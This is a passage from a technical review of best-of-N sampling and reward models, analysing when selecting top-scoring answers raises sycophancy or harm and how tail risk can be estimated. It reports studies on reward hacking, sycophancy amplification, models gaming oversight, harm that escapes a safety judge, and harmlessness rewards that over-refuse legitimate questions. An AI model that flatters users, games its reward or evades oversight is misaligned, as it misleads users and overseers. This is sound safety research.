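Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the results are mixed because reward models favor agreement on some prompts and correction on others. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

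Shapira and colleagues then ran best-of-N with a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The sorting of prompts had therefore predicted the behavior of a model that played no part in it. One weakness is that they produced the two groups of answers with different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding partly to tone.

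A difference in average score is most useful for predicting what happens at small N. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which a few exceptional answers reverse the effect of stronger optimization, and the same reversal can happen under best-of-N. Suppose half of all answers agree with the user's mistake and always score 1. The other half correct the mistake, and 1% of these corrections score 2 while the rest score 0. The chance of returning an agreeing answer rises from 50% to 96% at N = 7, then falls to 73% at N = 64 and below 1% at N = 1,000.

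Averaging over all prompts would hide much of the rise that Shapira and colleagues found. The problem is worse for harm, because most everyday prompts aren't dangerous. Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary, with a harm rate of 0.5%, and 5% are dangerous, with a harm rate of 5%. If selection cuts the rate to 0.1% on ordinary prompts and doubles it to 10% on dangerous ones, the average harm rate still falls from 0.73% to 0.60%.

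Opposite effects on different prompts might also help explain why preference training doesn't always make models much more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through training. The final models were more sycophantic than the base models, but preference training was not the main cause. For OLMo 3, on one measure, fine-tuning on example answers added 8.0 percentage points, preference training added 2.2, and a last stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers added 11.7. Much of the sycophancy in the responses that best-of-N selects from may therefore come from sources other than preference training.

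### Rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness or both

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a dataset with separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used it to train 54 small reward models, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. They tested these models on existing pairs of answers rather than by running best-of-N.

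When a request was dangerous and the right choice was to refuse, the harmlessness models ranked the refusal higher in 96% of pairs. Of the pairs that at least one of the two specialized models ordered correctly, the mixed models got only 43% right. Together, these figures imply that the mixed models preferred the wrong answer in more than half of all the dangerous-request pairs. If a language model's own answers resembled these pairs, best-of-two sampling with a mixed model would increase harm on dangerous requests.

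The mixed models did better at refusing offensive requests, getting 87% of those pairs right. An overall safety score for a mixed reward model can therefore hide a failure on one kind of harm. The study used small models with GPT-2 and SmolLM2 architectures, so larger reward models may balance the two goals better.

Reward models trained only on harmlessness scored the correct response higher in just 6% of pairs where the request looked dangerous but should have been answered. Best-of-N with such a reward would probably reduce harm largely by returning refusals, including to people with legitimate questions.

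A reward for harmlessness can also make the remaining harm harder to detect. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) studied this in reinforcement learning, with a safety judge called Jev providing the reward. By the end of five runs on a Llama model, a separate checker labeled 96–99% of answers to harmful prompts as safe or merely controversial. In all 11 runs that used Jev's probabilities as the reward, the harm Jev missed became rarer. But the harm Jev caught declined faster, so missed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm in almost all runs. When an openly available judge provided the reward, there were signs that missed harm increased.

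Best-of-N could concentrate harm in the same way. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful, and a judge scores nine-tenths of them below everything else but can't distinguish the rest from harmless answers. At N = 64, P_N falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but if the same judge were used to measure harm in the selected answers, it would detect almost none.

### What the results imply about the harm curve

For sycophancy, h(u) in the table below means the chance that an answer at rank u is sycophantic.

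| Study | What the reward model learned from | Outcome | Result as N grew | Shape of h(u) that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aminian and colleagues, Beaver | Probably helpfulness | Harmlessness rating | Worse at large N | Rises near the top |
| *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* | Answer quality, used after a safety filter | Unsafe answers | More common | Rises among answers that pass the filter |
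| Sharma and colleagues, N up to 32 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Answer and mimicry sycophancy | Less common | Falls overall |
| Sharma and colleagues, N = 4,096 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Sycophancy on the hardest misconceptions | Still about 75% | High at the very top |
| Papadatos and Freedman | Human and synthetic preferences | Feedback sycophancy | More common | None in the strict sense |
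| Shapira and colleagues | Human preferences | Sycophancy | Rose on some prompts, fell on others | Depends on the prompt |

The shapes are only the simplest ones that fit the results. At N = 32, only 3% of winners come from the top thousandth of the ranking, so harm could rise sharply there even if results improve up to N = 32. The misconception test did reach those ranks, but its answers came from a model told to deceive. No published experiment appears to have measured harm in the top thousandth of an ordinary model's answers.

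### Do good traits stay together at the top?

One reason to expect the highest-scoring answers to be safe is that traits in trained models often seem to occur together. For example, the survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues describes evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive people and game oversight. Good traits might also occur together, in which case an answer with an exceptionally high score for helpfulness would also be exceptionally honest and harmless.

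In the earlier Gaussian example where higher scores went to milder answers, harm disappeared as N grew because the returned answer only has to be harmless enough. This holds even though, as is commonly objected, the highest-scoring answer is rarely the most harmless one under a Gaussian copula, despite the correlation between score and harmlessness.

A better objection is that the evidence for bundles comes from comparing models, while best-of-N compares answers from the same model. A careful model may be both more helpful and safer than a careless one. But if someone asks the careful model for instructions that could hurt people, its most detailed answer may also be its most dangerous.

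The measurements support this objection. Under the same reward model, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell while feedback sycophancy rose, so even closely related faults don't always change in the same direction. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict inside reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova found that nearly half of the neurons they linked to the two goals were shared. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model shifted its behavior one way when the activity came from the helpfulness model and the opposite way when it came from the harmlessness model.

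Helpfulness and harmlessness may go together on ordinary requests, where a more helpful answer is rarely more harmful. On dangerous requests they often conflict, so it would be unwise to assume that the highest-scoring answers are harmless without measuring the harm in them.

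## Can a dangerous tail be found before N is raised?

A developer who has tested best-of-N up to N = 64 can't tell from those results what will happen at N = 1,000. Results at small N put almost no limit on results at large N unless the developer assumes that harm never rises with score, and that assumption is in doubt. To find out in advance, the developer needs harm labels for answers in about the top thousandth by reward score. Direct sampling can find these answers but takes a lot of compute, and newer methods might take much less.

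### What a good result at small N leaves open

Changing the harm curve in only the top fraction δ of ranks shifts P_N by at most Nδ, so the change is hard to detect while N is far below 1/δ.

Suppose a developer has measured a reward model's P_N up to N = 64, accurate to 0.1 percentage points. A second reward model differs from the first only in the top 1/64,000 of the ranking, where every answer is harmful instead of harmless. The second model's P_64 is higher by 0.1 points, too little for the developer to notice. Its P_1000 is higher by 1.6 points and its P_100,000 by 79 points.

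Gui and colleagues prove that the developer can't solve this problem by testing a little further. For any largest tested N and any margin of error, another utility curve fits all the results within that margin but eventually returns to its own average as N grows.

Dorner and colleagues prove a starker result for correctness. If a verifier's accuracy under best-of-N approaches a limit below 100%, then for any chosen N and any margin of error, there are two other verifiers that match its accuracy within that margin at every value up to the chosen N. As N grows further, the accuracy of one approaches zero and the accuracy of the other approaches 100%.

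They also study rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time until one scores above a threshold. A higher threshold requires more draws on average. Suppose a developer knows the exact accuracy at every threshold that needs at most 100 draws on average. Accuracy at stricter thresholds could still approach zero or 100%.

If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy under best-of-N never falls as N grows, so a harm rate of 0.5% at N = 64 could not rise at larger N. The developer still couldn't predict how much further the rate would fall. Dorner and colleagues show that a verifier with a concave curve and accuracy that approaches 100% as N grows can also fit the early results.

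A safety test needs that ceiling, but assuming concavity means assuming that harm never rises with score, which rules out a dangerous tail instead of testing for one. Measuring the curve can't confirm concavity, because most samples would contain none of the harmful top 1/64,000 in the example. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B as a verifier, even the part of the ROC curve they could measure was not entirely concave.

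### The cost of testing directly

The alternative is to run best-of-N at the intended N and check the answers it returns. If the true harm rate is P_N, the probability that m independently selected answers are all harmless is (1 − P_N)^m. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which this probability drops to 5%, which gives

P_N ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. To show that the harm rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 selected answers, all harmless. At N = 1,000, producing them takes 3 million samples, but people only have to label the 3,000 selected answers.

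One harmful answer among the winners raises the bound to about 4.7/m, so the developer would need around 4,700 winners to reach the same conclusion. A system within the permitted level can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, the chance of finding no harm in 3,000 winners is only 22%. A system will pass nine times out of ten only if its true rate is below about 0.0035%.

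The test takes the least compute when it uses one winner from each of 3,000 prompts, but it then puts an upper limit only on the average harm rate over prompts of that kind. An average of 0.1% could mean that one prompt in a hundred has a harm rate of 10%. Establishing the 0.1% limit for a single prompt takes 3 million samples from that prompt.

### Reusing a pool of answers

Separate runs at N = 1,000 discard 999 of every 1,000 answers. The pool method described earlier makes better use of them. For a pool of K answers to one prompt, let H_j be 1 if the answer with the jth-lowest score is harmful and 0 otherwise. An unbiased estimate of P_N, for any N up to K, is

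Σ H_j × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), summed from j = N to K

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that answer j wins when N answers come from the pool at random, because the other N − 1 must all rank below it.

With K = 256 and N = 64, the top answer gets 25% of the weight and the next gets 19%. The top 23 answers together get 99.9%, so a developer interested in N = 64 and above can leave the other 233 unlabelled with little effect on the estimate. The same pool gives an estimate at every N up to 256. It can also be used to compare reward models, because a new reward model changes the order of the answers but not whether they are harmful, though different answers may then reach the top and need labels.

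Reuse also reduces random error. If K is much larger than N and harm is about equally common across the ranks that matter, the pool estimate is as precise as one from twice as many separate winners. This gain disappears if the harm sits in a tiny region at the top. Reuse doesn't tighten the bound that follows from finding no harm, either. A developer who labelled all 3 million answers to a prompt and found none harmful could conclude that p is below one in a million, so the Np ceiling would limit P_1000 to 0.1%. Finding no harm in 3,000 separate winners gives the same bound.

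Small pools from many prompts can't replace one large pool from a single prompt. Gui and colleagues' 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems make 128,000 answers. On average, one of these ranks in the top 1/128,000 of possible answers to its own problem, but with only 255 others for comparison, nobody can tell which one. Best-of-N sampling at N = 256 selects only the top-scoring answer to each problem, which gives 500 selected answers. If the study had measured harm and found none in those 500, the upper bound on the average harm rate would have been 0.6%, and there would have been no useful bound for larger N.

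### Comparing the top answers with the average

Gui and colleagues propose a smaller test, which asks whether the top of the ranking is worse than the rest. They define the tail excess as

average quality above rank τ − average quality over all ranks

For harm, a negative value means that harmful answers are more common above rank τ than overall. Like P_N, the tail excess depends only on the order of the scores.

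They tested this on correctness in the 65 pairings of reward model and task described earlier, with the top four of 32 answers as the tail. They used each half of the prompts in turn to predict results on the other, which gave 130 tests. In nine of these, a maximum N chosen on one half clearly improved accuracy on the other. They compared how well different warning signals, measured on the half used to choose N, predicted those nine cases.

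The AUC in the next table is the probability that a signal ranks one of the nine cases above one of the other 121, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how well each signal predicted the size of the improvement.

| Warning signal | Needs labels | AUC (95% interval) | Rank correlation with improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | Yes | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.25 |
| Few pairs ordered correctly | Yes | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.26 |
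| Spread of the highest scores | No | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | −0.11 |

The tail excess and ordinary rank accuracy both did very well. Across the 1,089 pairs of one of the nine cases with one of the others, their error counts differ by only about 12. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data don't establish that the tail excess is better. With nine positive cases, eight of them from the same programming task, a small difference would have been hard to detect.

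More data of the same kind might not settle the question, because this benchmark contains no clear case of a reward model that ranks well overall but fails at the top. The tail excess would show its value on such a model, but here both signals led to the same warning. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that average rankings can predict failures in practice, and claim only that an average can't rule out a bad tail.

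The result also depends on how wide a tail is tested. In the earlier example, where 40% of answers in the top thousandth were harmful, the harm rate in the top eighth is only 0.32%, well below the base rate of 1%, so a test of the top eighth would find nothing wrong. In the top 1/64 the rate is 2.6%, close to the actual P_64 of 2.5%. A developer should therefore examine roughly the top 1/N of answers for the intended N, which again requires at least N answers per prompt.

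### Can scores without labels give a warning?

Scoring existing answers takes far less work than labeling them. Hsu and colleagues try to judge each prompt's risk from its scores alone. For example, they measure how closely the rescaled scores of the top 32 of 1,024 answers cluster near the maximum of 1. Their method selects more cautiously when many of these scores are near 1.

The best-of-N integral seems to rule out finding a dangerous tail before N is raised, since it implies that scores alone contain no information about P_N. For example, if the lowest-scoring answer is harmful and the highest-scoring one is not, swapping their labels puts a harmful answer at the top without changing any score.

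Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem with an extra assumption. They treat the score as an estimate of true quality on the same scale, with a limited average error. Let quality be 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score over ordinary answers. Applied to plain best-of-N, the error term in their analysis gives

P_N ≤ 1 − average winning score + ε × N/√(2N − 1)

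The last term is the largest average error that selection can produce, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average winning score can be computed without labels, so the scores do become informative once ε is known. If many answers already score close to 1, selection can raise the score only slightly, and even a small error may outweigh the gain.

But measuring ε requires labels, and ε may be as hard to estimate as the harmful tail. In the same example, 0.04% of answers are harmful and rank in the top thousandth. If the reward model gave those answers a score of 1 and scored all others perfectly, ε would be 0.02, and the formula's last term would be 11 percentage points at N = 64 and 45 at N = 1,024. About two-thirds of random samples of 1,000 labelled answers would contain none of these misjudged answers, and the developer would then estimate ε as zero.

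Most reward models don't satisfy the assumption about scale. Bradley–Terry training determines only the gaps between scores, so dividing by the maximum doesn't turn a score into a probability of being harmless. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

The poor result for score spread in the table shows that an unusually wide spread of high scores is not a dependable warning by itself. It doesn't refute Hsu and colleagues' method, because Gui and colleagues used a different statistic. They did so because the public scores lacked the normalization that the method requires.

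Labels on only the harmful answers would help more. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting how quickly incorrect answers become rarer as the score rises, which shows whether the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. This predicts the effect of large N only if the errors are independent of quality. Without that assumption, a developer has to compare the scores of harmful and harmless answers directly, which requires enough harmful answers.

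### Making harmful answers easier to find

When harm is rare, almost all the answers sampled for labeling are harmless. Importance sampling finds more harmful ones by drawing from a second model that produces them more often, then weighting each answer to correct for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates the second model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations, which makes compliance with dangerous requests more likely. If the second model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for one-thousandth of a draw. The weighted average of the harm labels is an unbiased estimate of the base harm rate p for the prompt being tested.

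Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling matched the harm rates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

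An estimate of p limits P_N, because P_N can't exceed Np. If p is one in a million for some prompt, P_1000 is at most 0.1%, and the developer learns this without drawing the 3 million samples that direct testing would need. But the limit is only as reliable as the estimate. Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to verify a rate of one in a million. If the altered model rarely writes some kind of harmful answer that the original writes, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. Finding no harm in m of the altered model's answers therefore doesn't justify the 3/m bound. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a judge that recognizes harm.

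A developer could go further and score the harmful answers. This step isn't in their paper, but it follows from the best-of-N integral, which can also be written as

P_N = p × average of N u^(N−1) over harmful answers

Scoring perhaps 10,000 ordinary answers, without labeling them, would show roughly where each harmful answer ranks. In the example with the harmful top thousandth, 4% of harmful answers rank that high, so 1,000 representative harmful answers would include about 40 from the top thousandth. Direct sampling would take about 100,000 draws to find that many. The reduction in draws would be smaller in practice, because the altered model's harmful answers are not representative and some would need much larger corrections than others.

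The opposite approach is to look for high-scoring answers and then label them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an answer's score passes a high threshold, where the score may come from a reward model. For a probability of one in 100,000, direct sampling may need about a million answers. The paper's method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to reach the threshold. It copies answers in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts their weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The original model still generates every word, and the estimate is unbiased, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

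For best-of-N, this method could collect answers from the top thousandth of the ranking without generating a thousand for each one. People would then label them, and the weighted share of harmful answers would estimate the harm rate in that top thousandth. Because Liu and colleagues don't steer the model toward a particular kind of harm, the same answers could still be used if the developer later changed the definition of harm. But copied answers share their opening words, so twenty harmful ones may all come from the same opening and provide much less evidence than twenty independent draws.

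A developer could at least use methods that need fewer samples to choose which prompts' answers to label. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* tried to predict which harmful requests Qwen 3 4B would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, after the model had refused each of them 100 times out of 100. Its method matched the accuracy of direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers, and it outperformed importance sampling. However, sorting prompts by risk is easier than estimating each one's harm rate.

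With any method, a result for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harm. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. At N = 1,000, the Np ceiling limits P_N to 0.1% for the original, but it is above 1 for the rewrite and so sets no limit.

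## Which changes to the selection rule reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Every selection rule gives each score rank a weight w(u), which is how many times as often the rule returns answers at that rank as the language model writes them. The harm rate is then

harm rate = ∫₀¹ h(u) w(u) du

A single draw has a weight of 1 at every rank, and best-of-N has a weight of N u^(N−1) at rank u. The harm rate can't exceed p times the largest weight. For best-of-N the largest weight is N, so the harm rate is at most Np.

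Most proposed alternatives to best-of-N sampling select the highest-scoring answers less often. This reduces the risk if those answers tend to be harmful, but passes over good answers if they don't, and a rule that uses only scores can't distinguish the two cases. Harm filters and reward-model ensembles instead change how harm varies with reward score.

We can test all of these changes on the earlier example with the dangerous top thousandth. Its base harm rate is 1%. In the top thousandth, 40% of answers are harmful, and the other harmful answers are in the lower half of the ranking. Plain best-of-N reaches its lowest harm rate, 0.26%, at N = 5.

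### Capping N

The simplest change is to stop at a smaller N. Gui and colleagues did this wherever the tail-excess audit gave a warning. In the six benchmark pairings whose highest-scoring answers were worse than average, all on programming problems, the cap and soft selection (described below) each raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Over all 65 pairings, the cap gained 0.85 points and soft selection 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance.

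A cap on N affects only the tasks where the audit gives a warning, so the developer loses nothing on the others, where N stays at 32. However, the developer needs a set of labelled answers for every combination of task, language model and reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that computes the best N from labelled answers. It looks for the N at which the slope of the best-of-N curve is zero. For harm, the condition is

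∫₀¹ h(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

Increasing N shifts weight from low ranks to high ranks. At the solution, the harm this removes from low ranks equals the harm it adds at high ranks. In the example, the solution is N = 5.06, which HedgeTune would round to 5, the correct answer.

That calculation uses the true harm curve. About two-thirds of labelled samples of 1,000 would miss the harmful answers in the top thousandth. The estimated harm rate would then fall with every extra draw, so the equation would have no solution and the developer would conclude that N should be as large as possible. Even with perfect labels, the equation can have several solutions, as in the earlier counterexample.

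### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N still draws N answers but picks one at random, favoring those with high scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version in which the chance of picking an answer is proportional to e^(β × score). When β = 0, every answer is equally likely to be picked, so the scores have no effect. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

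Because this formula uses the scores themselves, its results depend on their scale, unlike those of best-of-N. With β = 1, an answer that scores ten points above 99 equal rivals wins 99.6% of the time, so the formula barely lowers an outlier's chance of being selected. Replacing scores with ranks removes the dependence on scale. Gui and colleagues used ranks in their comparison, and Aminian and colleagues estimated them from 256 answers to each prompt.

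With ranks and many draws, the weight approaches

w(u) = β e^(βu) / (e^β − 1)

For β = 8, a few dozen draws come close to this limit. The largest weight is about 8 and, unlike the largest weight in best-of-N, doesn't keep growing with the number of draws. A developer can therefore generate more answers without selecting more aggressively.

A smaller N achieves nearly the same effect as soft selection with fewer samples. With β = 8, soft selection returns an answer with an average rank of 0.875, the same as best-of-7. It puts slightly more weight on the highest-ranked answers than best-of-7, whose largest weight is 7. This similarity probably explains why the cap and soft selection gained almost the same amount in the tests by Gui and colleagues.

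For soft selection, HedgeTune chooses β so that rank and true quality have zero covariance among the returned answers. β is too low if higher-ranked answers in that group still tend to be better, and too high if they tend to be worse. Khalaf and colleagues tested a tuned β on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a gold reward that they constructed to match the proxy score except at the top, where it fell as the proxy score rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft selection achieved about 10% more gold reward than best-of-N for N of about 50 or more.

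Aminian and colleagues measured how soft selection affects harmlessness in their experiment with provocative questions. With the weaker reward model, Beaver, it reduced the decline in harmlessness at large N, but the effect was small, and changing the reward model mattered far more. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmlessness ratings under Beaver stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 for every rule tested, while those under ArmoRM ranged from about 0.5 to above 0.8.

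Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of draws. The system picks a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one answer, and runs best-of-N with the result. Averaging N u^(N−1) over the possible values of N gives

w(u) = (μu + 1) e^(μ(u − 1))

When scores are spread evenly, this distribution is very close to the one that gains the most proxy score for a given KL divergence from the original model. Its single parameter also varies smoothly, whereas N must be a whole number.

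Randomizing N offers no extra protection against harm. The resulting harm rate is an average of best-of-N's harm rates at different values of N, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the example, drawing five answers on average gives a harm rate of 0.33%, compared with 0.26% for drawing exactly five. The random number is sometimes 1, which lets through harmful answers from the lower half of reward scores, and sometimes large, which makes harmful answers with top scores more likely to be selected.

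### Sampling from the top fraction

A rule with a firmer guarantee is to return a random answer from the top fraction q of the ranking. Jessica Taylor proposed this idea for AI systems in general in 2016, under the name quantilization. The weight is 1/q inside the top fraction and 0 below it, so

harm rate ≤ p/q

The harm rate reaches this ceiling only when every harmful answer is in the top fraction. With q = 1/64, the ceiling is the same as for best-of-64, but it does not rise as the system draws more answers.

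Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive the same rule from an optimization problem. They maximize the expected proxy score, minus a penalty for returning any answer more than M times as often as the language model writes it. The solution is to sample from the top 1/M of answers by proxy score. In practice, the system draws N answers and returns one of the highest-scoring N/M, rounded up, chosen uniformly at random. The largest weight is therefore at most M even when N is small, so the harm ceiling holds exactly.

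In the example, sampling from the top half gives a harm rate of 0.04%/0.5, or 0.08%. Best-of-3 returns answers of the same average rank, 0.75, but has a harm rate of 0.36%. The top-half rule never returns an answer from the lower half, and it multiplies the probability of the highest-ranked answers by 2, compared with 3 for best-of-3.

How much quality is lost by sampling from the top-scoring quarter of answers depends on where the best answers rank by score. If true quality rises with score under a Gaussian copula, this method gives 94% of the gain from best-of-7, which selects answers with the same average rank. But on the very hard problems from an earlier example, where only one answer in 10,000 is correct and the reward model always ranks correct answers first, it returns a correct answer 4 times in 10,000, however many answers it draws. Best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

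### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling returns the first answer that scores above a threshold. If the threshold is at rank 1 − q, it produces the same distribution as top-fraction sampling and needs 1/q draws on average. With a threshold at the top 1/N, it therefore averages N draws, the same number as best-of-N. Dorner and colleagues prove that, at the same average number of draws, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave, and that the two methods approach the same limit.

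The chance that best-of-N returns an answer at or below rank u is u^N. For rejection sampling with the same average number of samples, it is 1 − N(1 − u), or zero if that is negative. This is never larger than u^N, so rejection sampling shifts the returned answers toward higher ranks. If harm falls steadily as score rises, this shift never increases the risk of harm. As the threshold and N rise together, the harm rates of both methods approach that of the highest-scoring answers.

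When harm is concentrated at the top, the same shift can hurt:

| Average number of draws | Best-of-N | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 0.16% |
| 16 | 0.64% | 0.64% |
| 256 | 9.0% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 26% | 40% |

With few draws, rejection sampling removes the harm in the lower half of reward scores at once, while best-of-N removes it gradually. At 1,024 draws, every answer that rejection sampling accepts comes from the dangerous top thousandth of scores.

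The threshold is also hard to set. Scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a fixed threshold might accept a third of the answers to one prompt but only one in 10,000 answers to another. Selection would then be most aggressive on prompts where few answers pass. Estimating a threshold for each prompt takes extra draws. The number of draws also varies between requests, and with q = 1/64, about one request in 150 would need more than 320.

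### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule between best-of-N and top-fraction sampling. It maximizes the expected proxy score minus a penalty on χ² divergence, which averages the squared difference between the rule's weights and 1. Squaring makes large weights expensive. The solution is

weight = (score − threshold) / penalty strength, or 0 if the score is below the threshold

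Huang and colleagues call the rule pessimistic because it limits how much the system relies on high scores that might be errors. The threshold depends on the prompt, because the weights must average 1. To set it, the system draws N answers and finds the threshold at which their weights average 1. It then goes through a batch of answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it draws one more answer and returns that without selection.

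When scores are evenly spread, the weight rises linearly from zero at the threshold to its maximum at the highest score. The next table compares this rule with the others in the example. Each rule is set so that the returned answer has an average rank of 0.875, so the rules differ only in how they distribute weight.

| Rule | Setting | Largest weight | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | β = 8, many draws | 8.0 | 0.35% |
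| Best-of-Poisson | 7.8 draws on average | 7.8 | 0.34% |
| Best-of-N | N = 7 | 7.0 | 0.29% |
| Pessimistic rule | Threshold at rank 0.625 | 5.3 | 0.21% |
| Top-fraction sampling | q = 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.16% |

The harm rates rise with the largest weight because nearly all the remaining harm comes from the top thousandth. No rule can reach this average rank with a largest weight below 4. Even the best of the five rules therefore quadruples the harm from the top thousandth compared with a single draw, and it causes less harm overall only because it removes the harm from the lower half.

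### Is best-of-N suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible result even when the developer chooses N perfectly. Sriraman and Block, one of whom is also an author of the earlier paper, reply that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Both results can be true because they rest on different assumptions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
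|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Expected true reward | Win rate: how often the returned answer is truly better than an ordinary one |
| Reward-model error | Average squared gap between proxy score and true reward | How often the two disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better |
| Coverage of good answers | Average ratio of the ideal policy's probability to the model's, over the ideal policy's answers | How much of the ideal policy's probability exceeds M times the model's |

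The theory compares each rule with the ideal policy, a hypothetical way of answering. Coverage matters because no rule can return good answers that the language model almost never writes.

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores and C the average ratio in the first column. Huang and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule, with the right penalty, falls short of the ideal policy by at most a constant times √C × ε, and that no method can guarantee much better. For best-of-N with the best choice of N, the bound on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), and they construct cases where the shortfall is that large. With ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the pessimistic rule. The pessimistic rule needs on the order of 1,000 draws, compared with 100 for best-of-N. Drawing more answers doesn't weaken its guarantee, whereas the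 error term for best-of-N grows in proportion to √N × ε.

Sriraman and Block object that squared error doesn't suit a method that uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-N returns. They also argue that expected reward means little when developers learn about quality only from comparisons. Under their assumptions, one part of best-of-N's shortfall grows with N times the rate of pairwise errors, and the other shrinks as more draws make good answers easier to find. The best N balances the two, and no other method can do much better than best-of-N with that N. They also construct cases where the pessimistic rule does worse than top-fraction sampling by an arbitrarily large factor.

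Best-of-N fares better under win rate than under expected reward because win rate ignores how bad a bad answer is. The examples behind the earlier lower bounds involve rare answers, and misjudging them can greatly reduce expected reward while losing only a few comparisons. Win rate is therefore a poor measure of safety when harms differ in severity, since a fatal error and a clumsy sentence can each count as one loss.

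If harm is yes-or-no, the win rate against an ordinary answer is (1 + p − P_N)/2, so minimizing harm maximizes the win rate. Huang and colleagues also show that best-of-N has a nearly optimal guarantee if the ideal policy doesn't raise any answer's probability too much. A policy that only leaves out the harmful answers meets this condition.

Neither guarantee is informative about a rare harm. The earlier reward model that misjudged only the harmful answers in the top thousandth had a root-mean-square error of 0.02. For that model, the guarantee for the pessimistic rule allows a harm rate of about 2% even ignoring constants, while a single draw has a rate of 1%. Sriraman and Block's measure counts half an error whenever the reward model ranks one of two equally harmless answers higher. With a harm rate of 1% and continuous scores, the pairwise error is therefore at least 0.49, however well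 the model detects harm. The p/q ceiling is more useful because it requires no assumption about the reward model.

The experimental evidence for the pessimistic rule is also modest. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-8,192 on three sets of mathematics and science questions, using four reward models and answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The pessimistic rule was more accurate in eight of the 12 comparisons, but the error ranges overlapped in all but one. The exception was GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model alone and the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. The setup also gave the pessimistic rule an advantage, because the researchers reported results for its best penalty strength but kept N fixed at 8,192. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-N with a well-chosen N was mostly either more accurate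 or needed fewer samples in these experiments.

### Adapting the rule to each prompt

Best-of-Tails, a method from Hsu and colleagues, adjusts selection to how closely a prompt's top scores cluster near the maximum. When few answers score near the maximum, it behaves like soft best-of-N, on the theory that exceptional answers are rare and worth pursuing. When many do, it moves toward the pessimistic rule. A parameter α controls the mixture, from 1 for soft selection to 2 for pessimistic selection.

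Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 draws. They used three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and scored responses to general requests with a gold reward model. They report that accuracy and gold reward under best-of-N often rose and then fell as the number of draws grew. The pessimistic rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the pessimistic rule without the later decline. They present these gains as curves for each combination of models and did not measure harm.

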